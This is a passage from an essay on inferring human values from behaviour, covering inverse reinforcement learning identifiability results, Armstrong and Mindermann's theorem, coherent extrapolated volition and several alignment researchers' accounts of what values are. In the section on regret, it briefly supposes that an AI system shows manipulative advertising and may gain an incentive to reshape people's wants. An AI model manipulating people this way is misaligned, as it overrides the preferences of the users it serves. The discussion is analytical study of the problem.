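Anyone who tests whether a person values fairness has to infer her motives from her choices. Computer scientists have tried to automate this inference. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

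The input describes a person's environment and her behaviour. The description of the environment consists of the situations she can be in, the actions open to her, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. Her behaviour is given either as a sample of trajectories or as a complete *policy*, a rule that gives her action in every situation. The output is a reward function under which that behaviour earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally, and later researchers mostly relaxed this to allow some random mistakes.

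Ng and Russell already saw that a large set of reward functions usually fits the observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because then no action could be a mistake. They proposed choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but nobody has a reason to think that people's real motives maximise that margin.

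Any reward function that fits a person's behaviour is enough to imitate her, but predicting what she will do in a changed environment requires knowing the reward she actually cares about. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, citing the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when their circumstances change.

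### A hiker at a fork

Maya, another invented person, comes to the same fork every Saturday. The left path goes through woods and reaches a lake an hour later. The right path leads straight to C, a hilltop chapel. Suppose we know that the left path as a whole is worth 3 to her, and that she always takes it. If she acts optimally, C is worth at most 3, but it could be worth 2.9 or −100. Her choice gives us only a range for C's value, like Varian's bounds on purchases of rice.

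Now suppose a landslide had closed the right path before anyone began watching her. She would go left even if C were worth a million, so her walks put no limit on C's worth. Cao and colleagues prove that actions give no information about the reward in situations the agent cannot reach. Ana could not reach the job abroad until the offer came. Her assistant could calculate the job's worth from *w* only because the formula for R described it by the same two features as her evenings.

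Mistakes make the problem easier, which is a little surprising. Suppose Maya goes left on 88 Saturdays out of 100 and right on the other 12. The usual model of noisy choice, *Boltzmann rationality*, makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(value/λ), where λ is the noise level. The ratio of 88 to 12 then gives

difference in value = λ × ln(88/12) ≈ 2λ.

If the noise level λ is 1, C is worth about 2 less than the left path, so about 1. If λ is 5, C is worth about 10 less, so about −7. The observer can't work out the size of this difference without knowing λ, which Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows.

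In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) similarly prove that when people compare two courses of events, noisy comparisons reveal how much better one is than the other, whereas perfect comparisons reveal only which is better. But what noisy comparisons reveal depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, if Maya goes right on 12 Saturdays because she isn't paying attention, she would do so just as often if C were worth −100.

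### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even the 3 for the left path hides something. Suppose that a reward counts half as much for Maya if it comes an hour later. Then each of these reward functions makes the left path worth 3:

| What matters to Maya | Woods | Lake | Left path | Left path if she were more patient (0.9 instead of 0.5) | Bus straight to the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lake | 0 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 6 |
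| Both | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Only the woods | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Her behaviour at the fork is the same in all three cases, down to the frequency of her mistakes. Cao and colleagues describe every reward function that fits a given noisy policy. Pick any number *v* for how good it is to be in each situation, counting everything that may follow. For every such choice, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy:

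reward of an action = λ × log(probability that she takes it) + *v*(now) − γ × (average *v* of the next situation),

where γ is the discount factor. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The observer learns only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. So ten numbers stay free, one per situation, however long he watches.

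This often does no harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the model of noisy choice is correct, all reward functions that fit the behaviour rank policies in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. So an assistant that only advises Maya at the fork can use any row of the table.

Reward functions that fit the same behaviour can predict different choices when the environment or Maya's patience changes. If a bus begins to run straight to the lake, the ride is worth 6, 4 or 0 to her, depending on what she cares about, and she would prefer C to the bus only if she cares just about the woods. If she becomes more patient and a café worth 5 opens, she keeps taking the left path only if she cares just about the lake. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee carries over to new dynamics or,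 except in trivial environments, to a new discount factor. This is a formal version of the value generalisation problem, the difficulty of extending someone's values to new situations.

Chance adds another ambiguity. Suppose C is in fog half the time and is worth 1 to Maya on average. She may value it at 2 when it is clear and 0 when it is foggy, or the reverse. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old, the learned reward could have any value. For example, if a clear day is worth 500,001 and a foggy one −499,999, the average is 1 when half the days are clear and 10,001 when 51% are.

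That result is less damaging than it looks because it depends on huge rewards that happen to cancel. If we assume that every kind of weather is worth between −10 and 10 to Maya, the same change alters the worth of C by at most 0.18. This limit is an assumption about what she cares about and doesn't come from her walks, though few people would object to it. It narrows the possible values of C much less when the change is large. If the fog never returned, C could be worth anything from −8 to 10.

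### What more data can do

Observing Maya's choices at a different fork could help, as new prices did with the rice buyer. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, normally determines the function up to a constant. Suppose the bus runs on some Saturdays when the left path is closed, and Maya then takes the bus 95 times out of 100 and goes to C the other five. With λ at 1, the lake is worth about 3 more than C, so about 4, and the second row of the table is correct. Observing Ana's choice on the evening when her employer offered a taxi would have helped in the same way.

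Such demonstrations are hard to collect, so in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose them. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those that should reduce its uncertainty most. They prove limits on how much data the algorithm needs for the reward to transfer, and in their experiments it needed significantly fewer demonstrations. But the method requires somebody who can put the person in the chosen environment, and Ana's assistant can't send her abroad for six months to find out whether she should go.

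Asking for comparisons is easier, because Maya could compare an hour in the woods with an hour at the lake without waiting for a bus. In the analysis by Skalse and colleagues, comparisons reveal the reward of every step that could occur if the person compares all possible stretches of events, including single steps, and makes mistakes of a known form. Chatbot developers also use comparisons, but theirs cover only some of the possibilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such data identify differences in reward only on the comparisons they cover.

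Econometricians have studied the same problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they often settle it by assuming that the reward of one action in each situation is known. In the example with ten situations, this leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 observed numbers, so the equations have one solution. If the researcher sets the reward for "do nothing" to zero everywhere but Maya hates doing nothing in the rain, the equations still have one solution, but it is wrong. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise presents such assumptions as additions to the data, since expert behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

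All of these results also need a correct model of how choices depend on rewards. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in that model are harmless. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann choice can have the wrong noise level and still rank all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. If it only has to find the best policy, it is enough that the person takes the best action more often than any other. An algorithm that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any departure from them. A slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, which is worrying because psychologists have found that people don't discount at a constant rate.

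### Any values at all

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has no model of how rational a person is. They divide the person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

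They give this observer far more information than Ana's assistant has. He knows what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise, so he knows whether she would take the job abroad. He still can't work out what she wants, because for any reward function, some planner produces exactly her policy. The proof takes one line, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy.

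Three of these decompositions are especially simple:

| How Ana plans | Reward for what she does | Reward for anything else | How to serve her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Help her do it |
| She picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Stop her |
| She follows fixed rules and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |

Each fits all 300 evenings, and would also fit a taxi evening and two years abroad. So new environments, which solved Maya's problem, don't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and co-workers to show that, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

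Nobody believes that Ana is trying to make herself miserable and failing, but other rival explanations of behaviour are more plausible. A user of an AI system may have a bias towards learning more from good news than from bad. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a passive observer cannot distinguish such a user from an unbiased one whose environment has rewards on a different scale. If someone keeps returning to a restaurant after one excellent meal and four poor ones, she may love its food, or she may have learned more from the good meal than from the poor ones.

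The theorem shows that behaviour doesn't settle which row of the table is true, but there may still be a fact about which one is. On the radical behavioural view, there is nothing beyond the policy, so the three rows are one theory written in three ways. Someone who holds this view can predict Ana perfectly but cannot explain why helping her home is better than stopping her. That seems to me a serious problem, at least for anyone who wants an AI to help people and not only predict what they do.

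An internalist can look inside the agent for a difference that behaviour doesn't reveal. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, and would lose only if Bob had the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same decision. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

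Even then, we would have to trust that a variable called "board" stands for the cards on the table, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in practice we could watch Alice in other games, such as ones where she knows Bob's hand, but they add that people who interpret each other this way already make many normative assumptions.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

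The natural reply is that scientists always face rival explanations and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a decomposition by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. A program for any correct decomposition therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself.
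2. All three rows of the table come from the policy by short additions. For the first, it is enough to write "the reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise" and "pick the highest reward". So these decompositions are about as simple as any can be.
3. Take any decomposition, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. Even if Ana's true values gave the shortest program, their exact opposite would be close behind.

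These steps hold only for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. One could design a language in which the correct decomposition is a single symbol, but the designer would have to know the answer already. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't identify the correct decomposition either.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the decomposition people would find reasonable is more complex than its rivals. A reasonable account of someone has to include the exact size of each of her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is irrational. The conjecture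 is plausible, but even if it is false, the second and third steps are enough to make simplicity a poor guide.

The internalist's one remaining hope is that the shortest program for Ana's policy resembles what her brain really does, with parts that represent her family and the dark road. If so, the third row of the table would also contain her real wants, hidden inside the "fixed rules", but we could not tell which part of the program they were just from knowing that it was the shortest.

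### Speech is behaviour too

If people's behaviour fits every set of values, an AI can't decide between those sets just by asking people, because their answers are behaviour too. Ana's policy covers all situations, including the one where her assistant asks why she goes home, and "for my family" is her action in that situation.

So the theorem applies unchanged to her answer. In the first row of the table, she gets a reward for saying the words. In the second, saying them is the worst thing she could do, and she says them for that reason. In the third, she says them by rote. None of these explanations requires her answer to be true, so 300 honest-sounding answers would leave the assistant no better able to determine her values than it was after the 300 evenings.

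Ana's words help the assistant infer her reward function once it adds a normative assumption, such as "if Ana calmly says that she values something, she probably does". This assumption connects the meaning of her sentence to her reward function, and nothing in the record of her behaviour makes that connection. The assistant must also know what the sentence means, and Davidson's interpreter already needed the principle of charity to work that out.

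*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes an AI with an unlimited archive of someone's past and two possible worlds that would produce the same archive, although the person prefers different actions in them. Any method that uses only the archive must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The paper notes that "direct, reliable preference declarations" could distinguish them. I agree, but the declarations' reliability is the normative assumption. Honest answers would distinguish two Anas who differ in *w*, but an anti-rational Ana would give the same answers as the real one.

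The choice of assumption matters in ordinary cases. A man smokes every day and says he wants to stop. He values smoking if choices express values and speech is often just politeness, but he values stopping if calm statements express values and cravings are mistakes. An AI could record every cigarette and every conversation for the rest of his life without learning which assumption to use.

LaCroix appeals to underdetermination in arguing that alignment needs linguistic communication. But speech is underdetermined in the same way, so the evidential claim needs a separate reason to trust reports more than conduct. That reason may well be that a sentence can concern a situation nobody has been in. A defender of the strict constitutive claim could say that Ana's sincere words make her value definite and so cannot misreport it, but her behaviour alone still doesn't settle which of her words are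 sincere.

I don't think the theorem is a reason to give up on learning values. It takes only a very weak assumption to rule out the anti-rational Ana: that people usually do better by their own standards than if they had done the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must already share normative assumptions not learned from observation. The hard part is stating these assumptions precisely enough for a machine and choosing among them when they conflict, as they do about the smoker.

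### Regret and people's models of themselves

Armstrong has proposed two sources for such assumptions, one of which is felt regret. If Ana stays late one evening and is upset about it afterwards, the assistant could count it as a mistake and not as evidence that she values overtime. This assumption is attractive because it uses the person's own standard. The poster experiment likewise used later satisfaction to judge a choice.

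But people regret good decisions that turn out badly. Someone who refuses a foolish bet on a horse may regret refusing if the horse wins. People may also fail to regret bad decisions they have forgotten or explained away. So the assistant would need a further rule about which regrets to count.

"Regret" has another meaning in the paper with Mindermann, where it is the expected reward a person loses by not acting optimally. They use it to describe manipulation, as when an AI system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. One decomposition treats her as rational throughout, so she now wants the product. Another keeps her original reward function and treats the purchase as something the system made her do. On the second account her regret is high, and the AI has overridden her preferences. But this calculation starts from a reward function, so unlike the feeling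 of regret, it can't help anyone choose one. An AI that gives a little weight to the first account may even have an incentive to manipulate people, if the new wants are easy enough to satisfy.

Armstrong's other proposal uses a person's model of herself. People roughly divide their own behaviour into what they want and where they go wrong. The sentence "I want to be home for dinner, but I can't say no to my boss" describes both a reward function and a planner. An AI could adopt that division instead of inventing one, which would make the problem much smaller.

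But these self-models change with the occasion. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions affects what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The participants in the choice blindness experiments had self-models that included reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. A self-model is probably better evidence when someone gives it repeatedly and in different moods, but that is another normative assumption.

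### Recovering values in restricted settings

Researchers recover something like values from choices when they restrict the problem enough. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how much people care about a stranger's payoff. In each round, a participant chose between two options. Each option gave 1 to 5 points to her and 1 to 5 points to another player, who could do nothing in return.

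If a participant turns down 5 points for herself and 1 for the stranger, and takes 4 each instead, she may care about the stranger or she may dislike being ahead. A choice between 2 points each and 2 for her with 5 for the stranger helps to distinguish these motives, because only caring about the stranger gives her a reason to choose the second option. Stanley and colleagues drew payoffs at random from all 625 possible games and compared 526 formulas for utility. In the formula they selected, most people gave the stranger's payoff a positive weight, but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. They also minded being ahead more than being behind, whereas participants who had to predict others' choices expected the opposite.

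This worked because the experimenters excluded almost everything else. The players couldn't retaliate or bargain within a round, and the model left out reputation, intentions and social norms. The participant knew exactly what each option would bring. The formula had seven parameters, and a Boltzmann rule like the one used for Maya linked utility to choice. Stanley and colleagues warn that a formula without a separate term for altruism would record concern for others as dislike of inequality. The weights summarise well how people divide small numbers of points, but they don't show how Ana weighs her family against a career.

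Some assumptions about the person's behaviour are also necessary. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what is good for her. If we assume only that her average performance approaches the best possible, her behaviour reveals her favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how she ranks the others. If her choices follow a Boltzmann-type rule, the paper gives an upper bound on the error in the inferred reward function, which depends on how often she visited each situation. But a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know exactly what every action is worth to her, which a learner doesn't.

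Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method that starts from a list of named values supplied by its designers. The method learns how well each action serves each value and how much weight each agent gives each value. It combines the values in a weighted sum and assumes that they are the main thing guiding the agents' behaviour. The researchers tested it on a simulated firefighting scenario and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

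Some of the values in the driving simulation are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn, and Ana's evenings are the extreme case of this. If she really wanted time away from her boss, a method that considered only family and driving would still divide her 300 evenings between those two.

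## 2004 to 2026: alignment researchers dispute what human values are

A value-learning method that starts from a list of values cannot find a value that its designers left out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, instead of starting from a list, and act where those wishes agreed.

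### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, wrongly guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is box A but his *volition* is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows that Fred wants the diamond and that it is in box B does not help him by handing him box A.

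Fred needs only one fact, but Ana would need much more than that to decide about two years abroad. To extrapolate her volition, an AI needs a procedure that takes knowledge about her, perhaps a complete readout of her brain, and predicts what she would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky lists four improvements:

1. She knows more, like a Fred who knows where the diamond is.
2. She thinks faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought.
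3. She is more the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. His brain shows that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing. If this belief would deepen over the years, and Fred would be horrified by the murder once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of his volition.
4. She has grown up further together with other people, because people's wishes develop through contact with others.

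The AI makes this prediction for everyone and looks for agreement, giving more weight to wishes that are strong and clear. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

In Fred's case, a belief he can state overrides a desire he hides, but the procedure keeps whatever would survive the improvements, whether that is a stated belief or a feeling. Huck Finn's feelings would presumably override his stated principle that Jim is property, because he would give up that principle first if he knew more.

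Yudkowsky expected some volitions to be hard to extrapolate. A volition has *spread* if extrapolating it gives several likely answers, and *muddle* if the volition contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both if she got a banana and if she didn't. Its *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now.

Suppose the AI gives Ana a 30% chance of wanting the job after a year's reflection. Under Yudkowsky's definition, this spread could come from true randomness, from facts the AI lacks, or from a calculation too long to finish. In the first case, her preference is indeterminate, because there is no fact yet about what she would want. In the other two, it is underdetermined, because there is a fact that the AI has not found. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to treat all three cases alike, by leaving the problem open and calling a programmer, or shutting down, instead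 of guessing. But more research on Ana could help only if there is a fact to find.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online restatement of the proposal, discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these preferences, but an AI could still help her in sensible ways that don't require her to have had a consistent ranking all along. It could offer all three at once and see which she takes, give her the one she would enjoy most, let her choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous, or work out what she would ask for once she understood that her preferences are circular.

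The proposal therefore does not require people to have determinate values on every question. According to Arbital, the AI should leave people alone where their extrapolated wishes do not agree, as may happen with pizza toppings. If their wishes agreed on nothing, not even on survival, that would mean the designers had probably chosen a bad definition of extrapolation. This inference is reasonable in the case of survival, but it makes it hard to say what result would show that people have nothing to extrapolate.

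The result of extrapolating someone's wishes depends heavily on the procedure. Yudkowsky remarks that one could call it "extrapolation" to imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and then decode the waving of its leaves. Infants are a more serious case, because he suspects that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult and that only genes and parents direct the child toward adulthood. An AI that extrapolated the infant's mind alone might produce a vastly more capable infant. Yudkowsky therefore wants the extrapolated wishes of humanity to decide what infants grow into. An infant can have a definite desire for a ball even though nothing in her alone determines what she would want as an adult.

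Arbital concedes that even terms such as "know more" seem to depend on values. Choosing which changes to a person count as improvements requires a normative assumption. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace. He declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a good way to start with a description of a good world to live in.

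### Concepts formed around rewards

Yudkowsky's AI might read volitions from brains, but he did not say what in a brain would count as a value. Other alignment researchers have tried to. Turchin and Denkenberger's *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* (2019) surveys 22 of them and finds that most of their theories are close to either the internalist view or the behavioural one. The survey also cites Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem that any values fit any behaviour. He complains that researchers often describe a procedure for finding a person's true reward function without defining what would make it the true one, which makes it hard to get the procedure to converge on it.

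In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) offered an internalist definition of values. He objected that economists treat a preference as a black box that turns situations into choices. In one psychological test, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get two, although they understand the rule. An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

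A black box also gives poor guidance in new situations. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that this seemed acceptable because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. An AI that had learned only that people want ownership to extend upwards indefinitely could not have concluded that the change was acceptable, because it would not have learned why they wanted this.

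Sotala's own account starts from the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which is what an agent gets now, and the value of a situation, which is the reward the agent can expect from there on. An animal that can reach a clearing with berries by four different paths benefits from having one concept for being on any of them, because they all lead to the same reward. Sotala cites a DeepMind AI system that learned to play 49 Atari games. Its internal representation of *Space Invaders* grouped screens with similar expected scores, even when that put different-looking screens close together and similar-looking ones further apart.

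He therefore defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person was rewarded, and which the person now values for their own sake. He suggests that the brain partly stores the value of a concept as *affect*, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with it. This feeling can spread to things associated with the concept, so someone attacked on a street may come to dread the street itself. The feeling also depends on the person's state. Similarly, rats normally dislike very salty water but start to want it when they lack salt, even before tasting it in that state.

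Words have no special role in Sotala's account. Sotala says that any concept a person has, conscious or not, can be a value, and the Atari system formed its concepts without language. Ana's "home" could therefore be a definite value even if she had never named what she likes about it.

To advise her, Sotala's AI would first find out what rewards her, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank the options. If it was still unsure about the job, it would estimate how rewarding life abroad would be for her and predict how she would come to value it. This goes well beyond her 300 evenings, but people adapt, so she might be content abroad after a year and still be right, by her present values, not to go. The AI would also have to check whether she would approve, by her present values, of what it does. Sotala uses this check to rule out rewriting her brain so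 that she enjoys everything.

He admits two limits on what an AI could conclude. Brains have partly separate mechanisms for wanting and liking, and he treats liking as the better guide to values because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. It is a normative assumption about the brain, just as trusting calm statements is a normative assumption about behaviour. He also expects people's values to conflict, and thinks the order in which someone works through her conflicts could change which values she ends up with. If so, reflection might lead Ana to any of several sets of values, and her present brain does not determine which.

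### Emotions shared with other mammals

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into three components: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the shared component, Sarma and Hay use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven. These are seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and a system for panic and grief, which separation from a caregiver sets off in young animals. The circuits lie mostly in older parts of the brain below the cortex, the outer layer that is so large in humans.

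Sarma and Hay propose the seven systems as a *prior*, the set of assumptions a learner has before it sees any evidence. They don't claim that an AI could read a person's values off these circuits. Without a good prior, a household robot might learn that the family cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it. A learner with a better prior needs fewer examples, so it has fewer chances to do damage while it learns.

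They also hope that many conflicts between people or cultures concern positions rather than underlying values. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and another wants Italian for the noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both. But the friends find this solution by telling each other what they like about the food, which they could not have learned from knowing that both are mammals.

The prior lets the assistant extrapolate beyond its record of Ana. She has never been away from her family for longer than a working day, but a mammal with a system for separation distress will probably find two years away hard. The prior doesn't help the assistant choose between the explanations of her evenings, because every mammal has both the care and grief that fit a woman who goes home for her family and the fear that fits a woman who avoids the dark road.

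Turchin and Denkenberger like using a prior but ask why it should come from mammals rather than apes or all vertebrates, and whether the choice of these seven systems is arbitrary. Sarma and Hay could answer that a starting point only has to be useful. That answer would be inadequate for a definition of human values, but Sarma and Hay don't offer one.

### Values as products of evolution

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences and traces them much further back than mammals, to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries, but an animal that finds the berries bitter can spit them out before they kill it. The animal has then made the selection itself, and Heylighen calls the mechanisms that allow this *vicarious selectors*, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell.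 Even a bacterium has one, since it changes direction when it senses food becoming scarcer.

Evolution later added more selectors. Pain makes a person pull back from a thorn bush, and imagination lets her avoid the bush before it hurts her. Heylighen stresses that these mechanisms work on different problems and timescales and never combine into a single score. If he is right, an assistant that sums up Ana's values in one number *w* leaves out most of them.

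By this definition, the constitutive claim is false of every organism that cannot speak, though its defenders were not thinking of bacteria. Heylighen's account of human beings is more relevant. He thinks people can formulate only the "tip of the iceberg" of their values, and that the rest are drives, intuitions and feelings.

He also holds that language models absorb human values from text, even though he thinks most values are unspoken. He explains that the models learn statistical patterns, so they do not depend on anyone having stated the values. A novelist who describes a family going quiet at dinner relies on values that neither she nor her characters state, and a model that predicts the next line has to pick up something of them. So even if an AI can learn values from language, those values need not consist of statements.

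Another evolutionary account is meant to replace Yudkowsky's proposal. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley (2025) defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes humans, as social animals, prefer. They include liking flowers, honesty and mild temperatures, as well as the compromises that allow people to live together. He admits that evolutionary psychology has many plausible but untested stories, and he offers his definition only to specify what an AI should study, without claiming to describe it fully.

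Dearnaley says explicitly that these adaptations give only an approximate *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and not others, rather than a utility function. Human extinction ranks below both a world where Ana stays and a world where she goes, but evolution may have left the last two unranked. Three complete rankings would then fit equally well, one with "stay" at the top, one with "go" at the top, and one with the two tied. Adaptations provide less of a ranking for questions further from the conditions in which humans evolved, and little or none for the geography of Jupiter's moons.

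A critic replied that people's evolved values are a poor thing to copy into an AI because they conflict and include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe. Dearnaley answered that by "human values" he means the values on which the great majority agree. That makes the definition safer but less informative about any one person. If Ana has a definite view about leaving her family that her neighbour does not share, her brain determines what she values on that question, but the definition does not.

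Dearnaley also ends up using extrapolation, the procedure he set out to replace, though only where old adaptations do harm. For example, people evolved to like sugar and fat, and many now eat too much of both. He finds that evolutionary psychology does not really answer whether an AI should respect that liking or the values people would have if they had evolved in a world of supermarkets. He therefore falls back on asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, adding "more evolved" to Yudkowsky's list.

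### Are values things or descriptions?

All these accounts assume that the word "values" refers to something in people. In 2019 Alexey Turchin, the survey's first author, argued that it may not. A utility function that a programmer gives a machine exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Turchin thought human values are more like the number of mountains in a massif with several summits, which an observer can count as one, two or three depending on how finely she divides it. Similarly, "Ana values her family" may be a handy summary of habits, moods, fears and social pressure, and someone who applies it to a new situation may be wrong.

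Turchin supported this with evidence that circumstances often matter more than character. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Turchin also cited an estimate by the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett that the correlation between a person's traits or past conduct and their behaviour in a new situation is at most 0.3, which means that traits or past conduct account for at most 9% of the variation in behaviour.

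Steady behaviour can also come from opposing motives that are almost equally strong. Perhaps Ana goes home every evening because her fear of a quarrel is slightly stronger than her wish to get ahead at work. A small change could then reverse her behaviour, and an observer could not predict this from 300 identical evenings.

This is a strong case against treating a short record as a stable character, but a weaker one against the existence of values. The number of mountains depends on a convention, but surveyors who measure the dip between two summits will all get the same depth. Likewise, how many values Ana has may depend on how we count, but what she would feel on her first evening abroad does not. The seminary students may have valued both punctuality and helping strangers, and acted on one or the other depending on whether they were in a hurry. Turchin also sets a very high standard when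 he says that values would exist only if we could find a brain region that stores them as explicit rules. The concepts and feelings that Sotala describes would fail that test but could still exist.

Turchin concedes that descriptions of values are not arbitrary, because at one level they match something real. People make claims about what they prefer, and these claims certainly exist, at least at the moment people make them. He doubts whether any deeper level of "true values" produces them.

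Even if stated preferences are the only definite thing in the area, that doesn't show that values are definite only when someone states them, as the constitutive claim holds. When Ana says "my family comes first", it is a fact that she said it, just as it is a fact that she drove home. It doesn't follow that her sentence is true, or that saying it made anything more definite. In the choice blindness experiments, people sincerely stated a preference for a face they had rejected.

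Turchin himself distrusts such statements. He thinks people often make up socially acceptable lists of goals when asked, and that these lists predict their behavior poorly. He also points out that the statements are ambiguous. Someone who says "I like poetry" may write it every day or read it twice a year, and may mean Homer or her girlfriend's verses. Spelling out everything the sentence leaves open would require describing most of her mind.

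A defender of the constitutive claim could say that a person's values are whatever she states at a given moment. Her values would then be definite, but they would change whenever she rephrased herself, and she would have none about anything she had not yet mentioned. An AI could record such values but never extrapolate them. Turchin's concession therefore shows that statements are easier to observe than whatever underlies them. This helps the evidential claim a little, since a definite record is a good place to start, but does not affect the constitutive claim.

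### Millidge's hypothesis

A better argument for the importance of language has to explain what it does inside a person. In 2023 Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, proposed that human values are primarily linguistic concepts. He called the proposal speculative and expected many of its details to be wrong. It goes roughly like this:

1. The cortex learns to predict what a person will see and hear, much as a language model learns to predict text. In doing so it builds a model of the world in which every concept has a position, and concepts that turn up in similar contexts lie close together.
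2. Value concepts become prominent in this model. People talk constantly about honesty and fairness, judge each other by them and teach them to children. A child who learns to predict what adults will call "good" acquires the concepts even before she cares about them.
3. Reward attaches to the concepts. Adults praise the child for telling the truth and connect honesty with words that already feel good to her. Eventually the idea of being honest feels rewarding in itself.
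4. The concepts steer planning, mainly when basic needs are met. A starving person looks for food. A well-fed one gets few strong rewards to guide her, so she asks what she *should* do, and her model of the world supplies actions that fit her idea of a good mother or an honest colleague.
5. The cortex also influences the brain's own reward signals. Acting on a value then becomes rewarding, and repetition turns it into a habit of thought.

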